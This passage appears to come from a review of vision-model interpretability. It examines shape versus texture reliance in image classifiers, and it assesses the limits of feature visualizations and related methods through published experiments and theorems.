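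The SDI depends on wavelet measurements that the researchers chose, and these may barely reflect some of the information that a network uses. Shrinking the pictures to 128 pixels before the calculation discards much of the finest detail, but the networks receive pictures 224 pixels wide. Blur could therefore destroy that detail with little effect on the index, making the networks seem more dependent on texture than they are. The same 800 photographs are also used both to choose the 15 combinations and to calculate J for the intact pictures. With up to 512 numbers per photograph to combine, some of the separation may be a coincidence of this set. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, which suggests that the trends don't depend on the formula, but they may still depend on the features.

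The model's scores can also be compared with people's, but differences and ratios give conflicting results. The basic ResNet-50 retained 49 percentage points less accuracy than people after shuffling and 18 points less after smoothing, which suggests that shape is its greater weakness. The ratios suggest the opposite, since it lost about three times as much accuracy as people did from shuffling and about ten times as much from smoothing. However, the smoothing ratio is sensitive to small errors because people lost only 2%. People also have cue preferences of their own.

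The hardest question is what shuffling a picture in 37-pixel squares removes from it. BagNets are a useful comparison because they add up evidence from small squares regardless of where those squares lie. Suppose a classifier uses windows 33 pixels wide. A window fits inside a single 37-pixel square from only 5 × 5 of the 37 × 37 possible starting positions, or about 2%. Nearly every window in the shuffled picture therefore crosses a seam and mixes different parts of the photograph. Even a classifier with no knowledge of the object's layout could fail on the shuffled picture.

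A window 9 pixels wide avoids the seams in 29 × 29 of its positions, or 61%, so a classifier that relied only on very fine detail should keep much of its evidence. The drop to 28% is good evidence that ResNet-50 needs more than such detail, but weak evidence that it doesn't rely on patches of surface around 30 pixels wide.

Whether a patch of that size shows texture or local shape depends partly on how the terms are defined. A patch of a cat's face may contain both fur and the corner of an eye. The cue-conflict experiment counted a wall of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues use "texture" only for repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and they suggest that the apparent preference for texture in that experiment may have been reliance on local shape. Under that description, both experiments could be detecting reliance on local shape.

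Kim and colleagues take a position between the two. They object that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture cues, but their own benchmark also indicates that an ordinary ResNet-50 does not rely strongly on texture. Kim and colleagues use shuffled patches to present texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues use them to remove shape. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified these patches correctly 63% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the line drawings that presented shape. The patches came from classes selected for their distinctive texture. Like the zebra and stone wall examples above, these results show that networks can recognise some classes from pieces of surface, which is hidden when results are averaged over all classes.

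Both sides of the dispute agree that a cue-conflict experiment measures preference and cannot by itself establish reliance. In both studies, convolutional networks lost accuracy when either fine detail or spatial arrangement was disturbed, so neither cue is dispensable. Converting images to greyscale reduced every ImageNet network's accuracy less than smoothing or blurring did. Some transformers lost less accuracy than ordinary convolutional networks, though training may explain much of this difference. The two sides still disagree about how to rank shape and texture, and the ranking changes with the operation applied to the images.

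### Removing a cue inside the network

The subtitle of Wang and Lu's 2026 study, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", refers to removing cues by intervening on the network's internal activity, not to removing them from the picture. A finding that classifiers keep using cues removed from the picture would undermine every test in this section.

They worked with pairs of pictures, such as a bird in front of water and the same bird in front of land, and ran both through the same network. At a chosen layer they took the activity at the positions of the background in the first run and replaced it with the activity from the second. The rest of the network then finished the calculation. They compared the effect with that of editing the picture itself:

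withdrawability = [z(image) − z(image with activity replaced)] / [z(image) − z(image with cue removed)]

As before, z is the score for the class the network chose on the original image. A value of 1 means replacing the activity has as large an effect as removing the cue from the picture, and 0 means it has no effect.

Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a transformer on the bird pictures and on a similar set of car pictures. In 86 to 93% of the pairs, depending on the network and the set, withdrawability fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three of the layers they tested. This began at a median depth of 57 to 66% of the way through the network. By then, the difference between the two runs had usually spread beyond the background's own positions. Replacing a larger area delayed the loss of control but did not prevent it. In the transformer, some of the information could also have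 moved to a token that summarises the whole picture, because the researchers never replaced that token.

This experiment uses the effect of removing the cue from the picture as the denominator of its score, so the results give no reason to doubt removal as a test of reliance. They do show that, in a network's late layers, editing the activity at a cue's location can have little effect even when the network relies on the cue.

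Wang and Lu "removed" a water background by replacing it with land, which is evidence for the other class. The drop in the score therefore combines the loss of one cue with opposition from another, so it may overstate how much the network relied on the water. When they chose the new background without regard to the bird's class, the depths at which control was lost changed somewhat, but their rank correlation with the original depths was still 0.79. In the car pictures, they could remove a second cue, an object placed near the car, without adding an opposing one, by restoring the background behind it.

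## The dumbbell with an arm attached: what feature visualizations can show

An experimenter who blurs, shuffles or stylizes pictures has to choose beforehand which cue to disturb, and few would think to test whether a network recognises dumbbells partly by the arm that lifts them. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gave a reason to test this in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They generated pictures of what one of their networks treated as a dumbbell, and the pictures showed dumbbells with parts of a muscular arm attached.

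### From noise to a picture

Such pictures come from activation maximisation. Training shows a network fixed pictures and adjusts its weights, whereas activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture:

1. Choose a unit and start with a picture x made of random noise.
2. Run x through the network, record the unit's activation a(x), and calculate the gradient ∂a/∂x. For each pixel, this gives the rate at which the activation would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter.
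3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) optimize a picture to activate a chosen unit, which can be in any layer. They took 2,560 steps for most of their pictures. To visualize a whole class, they prefer to maximize its raw score rather than its probability, because optimization can also raise the probability by weakening the evidence for every other class.

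Without further constraints, the result is mostly noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial attacks. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty, in a formula that Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write as

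x* = the picture x that maximises a(x) − λ · R(x)

The regulariser R(x) is large for pictures that look unlike photographs, and λ sets its weight. A common choice for R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the picture after every step has a similar effect.

Other constraints fit the formula less neatly. Many methods shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest constraint is a generative model trained on photographs, which limits the search to pictures the model can produce.

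### What the arm is evidence of

Mordvintsev and colleagues needed only a weak constraint to produce their images, such as requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in photographs. That constraint does not favour arms, so the arm in the dumbbell images must have come from the network, which is the best argument for the method.

Finding the photographs that most activate the "dumbbell" unit would have been less informative. If a weightlifter is holding the dumbbell in every photograph, the top ones will show arms whether or not the unit responds to arms. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation can separate what causes a unit to activate from what only appears alongside the cause.

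Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network's training photographs might not have included a dumbbell without an arm. Their post doesn't report any check of those photographs or any test on dumbbells alone, so the arm is a plausible but unconfirmed shortcut cue.

The picture also cannot show how much the arm matters. Suppose a network's score for "dumbbell" is 10 points for a dumbbell plus 1 point for an arm. Maximising the score produces a picture with both, because both raise it. A second network that gives 1 point for the dumbbell and 10 for the arm could produce the same picture. Removing the arm from a photograph that contains both would lower the first network's score from 11 to 10 and the second's from 11 to 1.

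A follow-up experiment could tell them apart. Researchers would paint the arms out of ordinary photographs of people lifting dumbbells and measure how much the dumbbell score drops. They would also paint out areas of the same size elsewhere, to check whether the editing itself causes the drop. If removing the arms lowers the score clearly more than this control does, the classifier is using them as a cue. The size of the difference and the number of answers that change would show how heavily it relies on them.

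Adding an arm to pictures without a dumbbell would be a useful second test, but it could not replace the first. Pasting in a patch often changed the retrained skin-cancer classifier's prediction, even though the classifier hardly relied on patches in ordinary images.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* comes closer to such a test. An activation atlas visualizes combinations of units that are often active together. One atlas helps explain why adding a picture of a baseball to an image can switch a network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". This change to the input supports the visualization, but it tests which cue determines the answer when cues conflict. Photographs of sharks rarely contain baseballs, so the switch cannot show how much the network relies on the same pattern when it recognises a shark.

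In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and the dumbbell example fits that advice.

### Object parts and the belief in shape

Researchers had also treated visualizations as confirmation that networks recognize objects by their shapes. "Inceptionism" describes networks whose middle layers detect "overall shapes or components, like a door or a leaf" and whose last layers assemble these into complete objects. In their paper on texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues call this view the shape hypothesis. They quote two influential reviews from 2015 that supported it, and list visualizations among the evidence for it. The visualizations they cite come from Deconvolutional Networks, a related technique that traces a unit's activity on a real photograph back to the pixels.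 In the higher layers, it often highlighted parts of objects.

Other evidence supported the hypothesis, including experiments in which networks' judgements of shape resembled people's. But in the cue-conflict experiment, the networks usually classified images by texture.

Feature visualizations of a network that prefers texture can still be full of snouts and wheels, because a picture of a snout contains fur as well as an outline, and the unit may be responding to either. People tend to name the shape when shape and texture disagree, so a viewer who sees a furry snout is likely to call the unit a snout detector even if it responds to the fur.

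Olah and colleagues describe a unit that could easily have misled them. Its visualization seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward-curving edges. They then generated several pictures for the same unit at once, adding a term that rewards differences between them:

diversity = − Σ cos(G(a), G(b)), summed over all pairs of pictures a and b

Here G is the table of channel pairs from style transfer and cos is cosine similarity, so the term penalises pictures with similar textures. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upwards, but they all showed fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

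The researchers corrected the impression given by the first visualization only because they generated further visualizations and checked real photographs. The diversity term can also mislead, because pushing the pictures to differ sometimes produces unrelated details, such as eyes.

The older visualizations may have been right about the units. A network may contain units for outlines and still classify by texture when the two conflict. Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks rely mainly on the shapes of an object's parts, which fits the visualizations fairly well. But the pictures alone could not have shown whether the networks relied on shape or texture, because nobody had separated the outline of a part from its surface.

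### Cues that the recipe hides

Every regulariser favours some pictures over others, whatever the network responds to. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this precise. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable picture when probability is proportional to

exp(a(x) − λR(x)) = exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor is independent of the network and acts as a hidden assumption about how pictures should look. The visualization mixes that assumption with what the unit responds to.

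A simple case shows how strongly a penalty on high frequencies can distort the result. Suppose a unit's activation rises by g for each unit of a wave's amplitude A, whatever the wave's frequency. Let the penalty be the squared slope of the brightness, averaged over the picture. For a wave with u cycles across the picture, this is proportional to u²A². The best amplitude is the one that maximises

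gA − λcu²A²

where c is a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives A = g/(2λcu²). A wave with 20 cycles therefore appears 100 times fainter than a wave with 2 cycles, although the unit responds equally to both.

The classifier of Corel photographs worked almost as well from the finest detail alone, so a visualization that strongly penalizes high frequencies could hide most of what such a system uses. Olah and colleagues and Fel and colleagues both point out that these penalties suppress real edges along with the noise.

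Some researchers replaced the blur with a bilateral filter, the kind that Burgert and colleagues later used to remove texture from photographs. A visualization made with this filter will tend to show outlines with smooth interiors even if the unit responds to texture, so it is poor evidence that a network prefers shape.

Olah and colleagues used a gentler method for most of their pictures. They adjusted the waves that make up a picture instead of its pixels, and scaled the waves so that fine detail builds up slowly but can still appear if the gradient keeps pointing toward it. Fel and colleagues found that this method no longer worked well on newer networks. Their visualizations of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer had far more high-frequency content than photographs do. They regard the excess as pollution that makes the pictures unreadable. Some of it might reflect cues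 that the network uses on photographs, but the visualizations alone cannot show how much.

Their solution is magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO. It fixes the amplitude of every wave at its average over a large set of photographs, Ā(u, v), and lets the optimisation change only the phases:

x(i, j) = Σ Ā(u, v) · cos(2π(ui + vj) + φ(u, v))

where i and j give the position in the picture. At each step the method adds some random noise, cuts out a random part of the picture (a quarter of it on average), and adjusts the phases to raise the activation. It needs no penalty term, because the whole picture always has the spectrum of an average photograph.

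Fel and colleagues justify fixing the amplitudes by noting that people recognise objects mainly from phase. That is a good reason to expect legible pictures, but no reason to expect a network to ignore amplitude. MACO cannot reveal a cue that lies in the amplitude spectrum of the whole picture. If a unit responds only to that spectrum, changing the phases does not affect its activation, so the gradient is zero and the picture stays as noise. If a network distinguishes two classes only by their overall amount of fine detail, the visualizations of both classes will still contain the same amount.

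The limit is less strict for smaller areas of the picture. Phases determine where detail appears, so the optimisation can leave one part smooth and put fine detail in another. A cue like the blurred background in the Corel photographs might therefore appear in some form.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that visualizations may have to depart from natural images to be informative about a model, "including spurious features", and that such pictures would do worse on their measures of quality. Two of those measures reward similarity to real photographs of the class. The third is the share of visualizations that other networks assign to the same class. For pictures made from a ResNet, VGG16 assigned the same class to 90% of MACO's pictures and 20% of those made with the 2017 recipe. This suggests that MACO's pictures show content that several networks recognise, but a picture showing a shortcut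 peculiar to one network would score lower on this measure.

In a vision transformer, the random crops and noise that made MACO's pictures look more like photographs also made them activate the network less. The pictures' average class score was about 5 with both, 8.2 without the crops, and 11.7 without either.

Comparing pictures made with the same visualization method avoids some of these difficulties. *Probing the Probes* (2025) does this for concept vectors, which are directions in a network's activity that stand for a concept such as "boat". It visualizes vectors found in two ways, one of which uses segmentations (outlines that separate an object from its surroundings). The vectors found with segmentations produced pictures of boats with less water, cars with less road and horses with less grass. The visualization method cannot easily explain this difference, because it was the same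 for both sets of vectors. The evidence is still a visual impression, though, and it concerns what the vectors pick up rather than what the network's answers depend on.

### Natural-looking pictures

More recent methods use diffusion models, which produce far more realistic pictures but make it harder to attribute the dumbbell's arm to the classifier. A diffusion model has also learned from photographs, and if dumbbells in those photographs usually come with arms, it may add an arm even if the classifier does not rely on one. Olah and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that with a learned generator, it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator.

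Zhou and colleagues try to control the generator's influence. Instead of looking for one picture with the highest activation, they draw pictures from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x))

p(x) is the probability the diffusion model assigns to picture x, and β sets how strongly the unit's activation affects which pictures are chosen. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to p, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

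They tested the method on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, using pictures that activated the features about as strongly as MACO's did. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people's ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO.

These ratings measure clarity, but a picture could convey a concept clearly and still leave out a cue the network uses. Zhou and colleagues concede that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that does not look natural. In another experiment, they guided the pictures towards a written prompt with increasing strength while keeping the feature's activation between about 16 and 18. The content of the pictures changed greatly, so strong activation does not guarantee that a picture shows what the feature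 mainly responds to.

### Descriptions in words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of pixels. A language model fills the gaps in a prompt, a diffusion model turns the prompt into a picture, and the classifier processes the picture. DEXTER then uses the gradient to find words whose pictures activate the chosen unit more strongly. To describe a class, it generates 50 pictures. A vision-language model captions them and summarises the captions in a report on the classifier's likely biases.

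For the class "dog sled", the researchers visualized the five most active features near the end of a ResNet-50. None of the visualizations showed a sled. Existing annotations also listed all five features as spurious, but the researchers did not test this by removing anything from photographs of sleds.

They came closer to a controlled test with two classifiers that sorted faces into people in their twenties and people in their fifties. One was trained on balanced data, the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. People who knew about these biases rated the reports about 4 out of 5 on average. But the ratings covered clarity as well as accuracy, and biased training data makes it possible for a classifier to use sex as a cue without proving that it does.

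In DEXTER's one intervention, the researchers added the most prominent cue from each report to the prompt, and the classifier's activation rose. This makes it less likely that the language model had invented the cue. But adding a word to a prompt can change many other things in the generated picture, and the test did not measure how much the classifier relies on the cue in real photographs.

DEXTER needs access to the classifier's internal calculations. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, use only the probabilities it returns, which is often all that a company offers to outside users. Their search starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object" and repeats a loop:

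1. A diffusion model makes a picture from the prompt.
2. The classifier returns its probability s for the target class.
3. A program compares s with a running average of earlier values to see whether the prompt is improving, and measures how far s is from a target level.
4. One language model uses this information to suggest a change, and another rewrites the prompt.

The loop stops when the classifier has chosen the target class for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each. UNBOX also takes words from the successful prompts, makes a picture from each word alone, and keeps the five words that score highest. By default, a prompt counts as successful once its picture reaches a 1% probability for the target class, which is ten times the chance level for 1,000 classes but far from a confident answer.

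The results suggest several shortcuts. Water, waves and sea animals often led a ResNet-50 to predict "snorkel", even when the image showed no snorkeling equipment. A vision transformer predicted "space bar" for scenes of typing whether or not the key was visible, and its "horizontal bar" class often responded to straight edges.

Carnemolla and colleagues selected these qualitative examples by looking at the generated pictures, the words and heat maps. The examples are somewhat stronger evidence than an abstract visualization of a unit, because the classifier gives the class name to a recognisable picture without the object. The surroundings can therefore be enough for the classifier to assign the class in a generated picture. Testing whether it relies on them in photographs of snorkels would require removing the water and leaving the snorkel.

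The quantitative test uses benchmarks with known biases, including one in which most waterbirds and landbirds appear on matching backgrounds. Starting from "a picture of a bird", UNBOX found "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The researchers used these words to pick out training photographs in which the bird and background did not match, then retrained the classifier to do well on the hardest groups. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the retraining used the true group labels.

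The words were therefore accurate enough to identify the photographs that mattered. This intervention on the training tests the usefulness of the words more directly than it tests the original classifier's reliance on each cue. It also doesn't measure the false alarm rate, which would require running UNBOX on a classifier known to ignore the background.

Carnemolla and colleagues argue that a poor match between UNBOX's words and the class name may reveal a real bias in the classifier, but it may also mean that the search failed. False alarms would be easy to overlook because a failed search could be mistaken for a bias, and only a separate test of the classifier can distinguish the two.

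A method that searches over text prompts can miss a texture that no short phrase describes, even if it never penalises high frequencies. UNBOX, for example, had difficulty with the howler monkey, whose photographs often contain dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes. Changing the prompt hardly affected the classifier's probability, and the search moved back and forth without settling.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) tests verbal descriptions against known answers. Its benchmark contains models with built-in reliance on particular visual attributes, such as one that responds to a car only in an urban setting. An AI agent describes the reliance and revises its description over several rounds, and the paper scores how well the description predicts the model's behaviour. The agent scored higher than three methods that do not revise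 their answers. All the methods scored lower when the built-in reliance was weaker.

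## Do feature visualizations predict what a unit does on real images?

A feature visualization can help uncover a shortcut only if it reflects how the network handles photographs. The optimisation does not guarantee this, because it can push a unit's activation far beyond its usual range. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that GoogLeNet's visualizations almost always activated their units about ten times as strongly as photographs that were among the most activating in ImageNet. When the researchers stopped the optimisation at the level that photographs reach, the pictures had little colour contrast and hardly showed anything meaningful. The legible pictures therefore come from a range of activation that photographs rarely reach, and a unit may behave differently there.

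### Following the activity through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good visualization of "cat" should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They tested this on the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for one class, so it is clear what each unit should respond to.

At each layer, they compared the activity that two pictures produced, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both pictures put the units in the same order, from least to most active, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They calculated it for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a visualization of a class with a photograph of that class. The score for the visualizations is

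similarity = [r(visualization) − r(different classes)] / [r(same class) − r(different classes)]

where each r is an average correlation. If photographs of the same class correlate at 0.30, photographs of different classes at 0.20, and visualizations with photographs at 0.21, the score is 0.1.

The score was near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. In the first two thirds, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza is. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The test used ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen classes.

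Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. The low scores show that the network processes visualizations and photographs differently, so what activates a unit in its visualization may not activate it in photographs. But a visualization can show the right cue and still score low. Suppose a "cat" unit responds only to fur. A picture filled with fur would be a faithful visualization, but it would lack the sofas, whiskers and outlines that photographs of cats share. Earlier layers respond to those too, so leaving them out would lower the score even if the visualization isolated the cue perfectly.

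The researchers accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features, such as edges and colours. But they object that the score is also low in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues described units that respond to parts of objects. This is more troubling, because a picture that shows a cat's features ought to activate the units for those features.

They also considered whether the scores are low merely because visualizations look unlike the network's training photographs. As a control, they used photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Two photographs of the same class from these collections still produced more similar activity than a visualization and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. The control is weaker than it seems, though, because both photographs in each pair came from the same collection, while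 a visualization and a photograph differ in both style and origin. Comparing sketches of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer match.

A high score would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on images in which cows always stand on grass. If the network's "cow" unit responds only to grass but its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the visualization passes the check and the shortcut stays hidden. A picture of bare grass would reveal the shortcut but would probably score lower, because it has less in common with the photographs. The check can give a reason to distrust a visualization, but it is poorly suited to choosing the one that best exposes a spurious cue.

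### What the best picture leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much even a perfect visualization could reveal. They treat a unit as a function that gives every possible picture an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualization method finds the pictures with the highest and lowest activations and reports both values. The user can then apply any rule to predict the unit's activation for new pictures.

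Always guessing the value halfway between a unit's two extremes takes no understanding of the unit, and the error is at most half the range, [f(max) − f(min)]/2. The theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same best and worst pictures and the same extreme values, for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range.

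The proof uses a gradual change from a picture that puts two units at their minimum to one that puts both at their maximum. The first unit stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs to its maximum, while the second reaches its maximum by halfway and stays there. Their extremes are the same, but at the halfway picture the first is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, so any single prediction for that picture must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. Even a prediction of only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum will be wrong for one of them.

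Knowing more about the unit helps less than one might expect:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation, at least roughly? | Can they tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network, even one fitted to data | No | No |
| Its activation cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of flat or evenly sloping pieces | No | No |
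| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted single input plus a constant | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| It always has the same activation | Yes, exactly | Yes |

"No" means that no rule works for every unit of that kind. For convex units, for example, the guaranteed error could be less than half the range but cannot be less than a quarter of it.

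The row on weighted sums bears directly on shape and texture. Suppose two units respond to the amount of an animal's shape, s, and of its texture, t, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

f = 0.1s + 0.9t

g = 0.9s + 0.1t

| Picture | Unit f | Unit g |
|---|---|---|
| Full shape and full texture | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Shape alone | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Texture alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |

These units share their best and worst pictures, like the two networks that weighed a dumbbell and an arm differently, so perfect visualizations of them would be identical. For someone who has seen only these extremes, the best prediction of the response to shape alone is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 for both units. Any other prediction is off by more than 0.4 for one of them. But one more test, with a picture that has the shape but not the texture, reveals both weights.

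The paper's proof for weighted sums omits this case. It treats any such unit with its minimum at s = 0 and t = 0 as fully recoverable, but here the extremes show only that the two weights add up to 1. The omission makes visualizations look slightly more informative than they are, so it does not weaken the paper's conclusion.

### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem rules out a guarantee that feature visualizations predict what a unit does on real images, but it does not show that they usually mislead. How often they mislead depends on which functions training tends to produce, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. They point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not contrived ones that a network would never learn.

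Experiments on texture bias suggest that pairs like f and g are realistic. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures relied on shape and texture very differently from the one trained on photographs, yet it also recognised ordinary photographs, which contain both cues. This doesn't establish whether the two networks' visualizations would look alike, because real visualizations only approximate the best picture and also depend on the regulariser.

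The theorem also defines failure by a rule's largest error on any possible picture, and most possible pictures are noise that no camera would produce. A rule could therefore be nearly right for almost every photograph and still fail.

Geirhos and colleagues note that the theorem's reasoning about visualizations also applies to the handful of photographs that activate a unit most, because two units can respond most strongly to the same five or ten photographs and respond differently to all others. Neither the visualizations nor these photographs show the user how a unit responds to images between the extremes.

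If simpler functions are easier to predict, people should do better with units whose activation changes more regularly. To test this, the researchers started from strongly activating photographs, optimised them further, and measured how sharply the direction of the optimisation turned from one step to the next. Across 84 units, people's predictions tended to be worse when the first steps turned more sharply (a correlation of −0.36). But a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with people's predictions. The researchers regard the evidence as preliminary.

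Feature visualizations also pose a practical risk, because someone who controls a network can alter them while barely changing how the network behaves on photographs.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested whether visualizations help people predict a unit's response in typical cases. They showed participants nine reference pictures that strongly activate a unit in GoogLeNet and nine that activate it least, along with two new photographs, one from near the top of the unit's activation range and one from near the bottom. Participants had to choose the photograph that activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The reference pictures were either visualizations or ImageNet photographs, and some trials had no reference pictures.

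In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with visualizations, 92% with photographs, and close to chance without either. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that the photographs helped more.

The gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72% of the time with visualizations and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants. Publications often print only one strongly activating visualization of a unit. When people saw just one, they were right about 65% of the time, compared with 73% for a single photograph.

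Published visualizations may be unusually clear, so the first experiment included nine units that the researchers had picked because their visualizations seemed easy to interpret. People did slightly better with these than with randomly chosen units, but the difference was not significant.

Visualizations clearly provide some information about real images. The comparison with photographs is less conclusive, because participants can answer correctly by recognizing anything that usually appears with the cue. If a unit responds to feathers, the reference photographs and the correct answer will probably all show birds, so a participant can match them without learning that the unit responds to feathers rather than beaks. Olah and colleagues had recommended visualizations because they might separate what causes a unit to respond from what usually appears alongside it, but this task does not test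 that.

### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that advantage more fairly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly, which requires some idea of what part of the photograph matters.

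The researchers recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions. The two lead researchers also did the task to estimate how well a motivated expert could do.

| Reference pictures | Online participants | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66% | 70% |
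| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference picture helped, but visualizations helped no more than photographs. Combining the two, as many researchers recommend, did not help further.

People could score 60% without any reference pictures because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the sky. Two simple rules were each right 63% of the time: choosing the copy in which the most prominent object is less hidden, and choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. People who saw visualizations therefore did only four or five percentage points better than rules that use no information about the unit.

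*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

By this measure, visualizations scored about 0.32 in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues and only 0.07 or 0.08 here. Visualizations can help people distinguish the photographs that activate a unit most from those that activate it least, while giving them little help in identifying which part of a photograph the unit responds to. Identifying the part matters more for finding shortcuts, because a "horse" unit that responds to photographs of horses could be responding to the horse or to the fence.

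Participants who saw visualizations also disagreed more about which copy to choose. Average agreement between pairs of participants, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.14 with visualizations, 0.33 with photographs and 0.28 with no reference pictures.

Some of the difficulty came from the task, because the two squares sometimes had similar effects on the unit. People tended to do better when the effects differed more. For most units, they scored close to chance or just above it, but a few units were easy, including one that apparently responded to yellow and black. A square 90 pixels wide hides an object's outline and surface together, so the experiment could not show whether people had learned which of these the unit responds to.

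### Less extreme photographs and newer networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and units in later networks might be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million.

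Neither larger networks nor more training data made the units easier to predict. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Visualizations helped less than photographs in all seven networks for which the researchers made them. They made none for the two vision transformers because the usual method did not produce coherent pictures. Visualizations helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks than for an ordinary one, but photographs still helped far more.

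The most damaging result came from making the photographs in the task slightly less extreme. Until then, the photographs to choose between had come from the very ends of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers instead used photographs at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit strongly, and correspondingly weak ones at the other end. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the references were visualizations, and it also dropped sharply when they were photographs.

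The researchers considered whether this change was unfair, since a unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and to another just below them. They found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the high end. This makes two distinct kinds of response less likely, although two overlapping kinds could also produce a smooth curve. In either case, people learned little from the reference pictures about how units respond to photographs that activate them strongly but not maximally. Most photographs that a classifier has to label activate any given unit less strongly than these do.

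Participants also could not rely on their confidence when they used visualizations. Their confident answers were more often correct than their less confident ones for at most two networks, compared with almost all networks when they used photographs.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this task. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should then have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating reference pictures. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 had seemed slightly easier to understand than this transformer (83% against 80%), but the transformer's score is further above its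 new baseline (27 points against 23).

The same flaw probably raised the scores in the earlier experiments that showed weakly activating pictures, including the 82% for visualizations. It does not explain why people did better with photographs than with visualizations, because they saw both in the same arrangement. They also did better with a single strongly activating photograph than with a single visualization, when there was nothing to rule out.

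### Pointing at a feature and describing it

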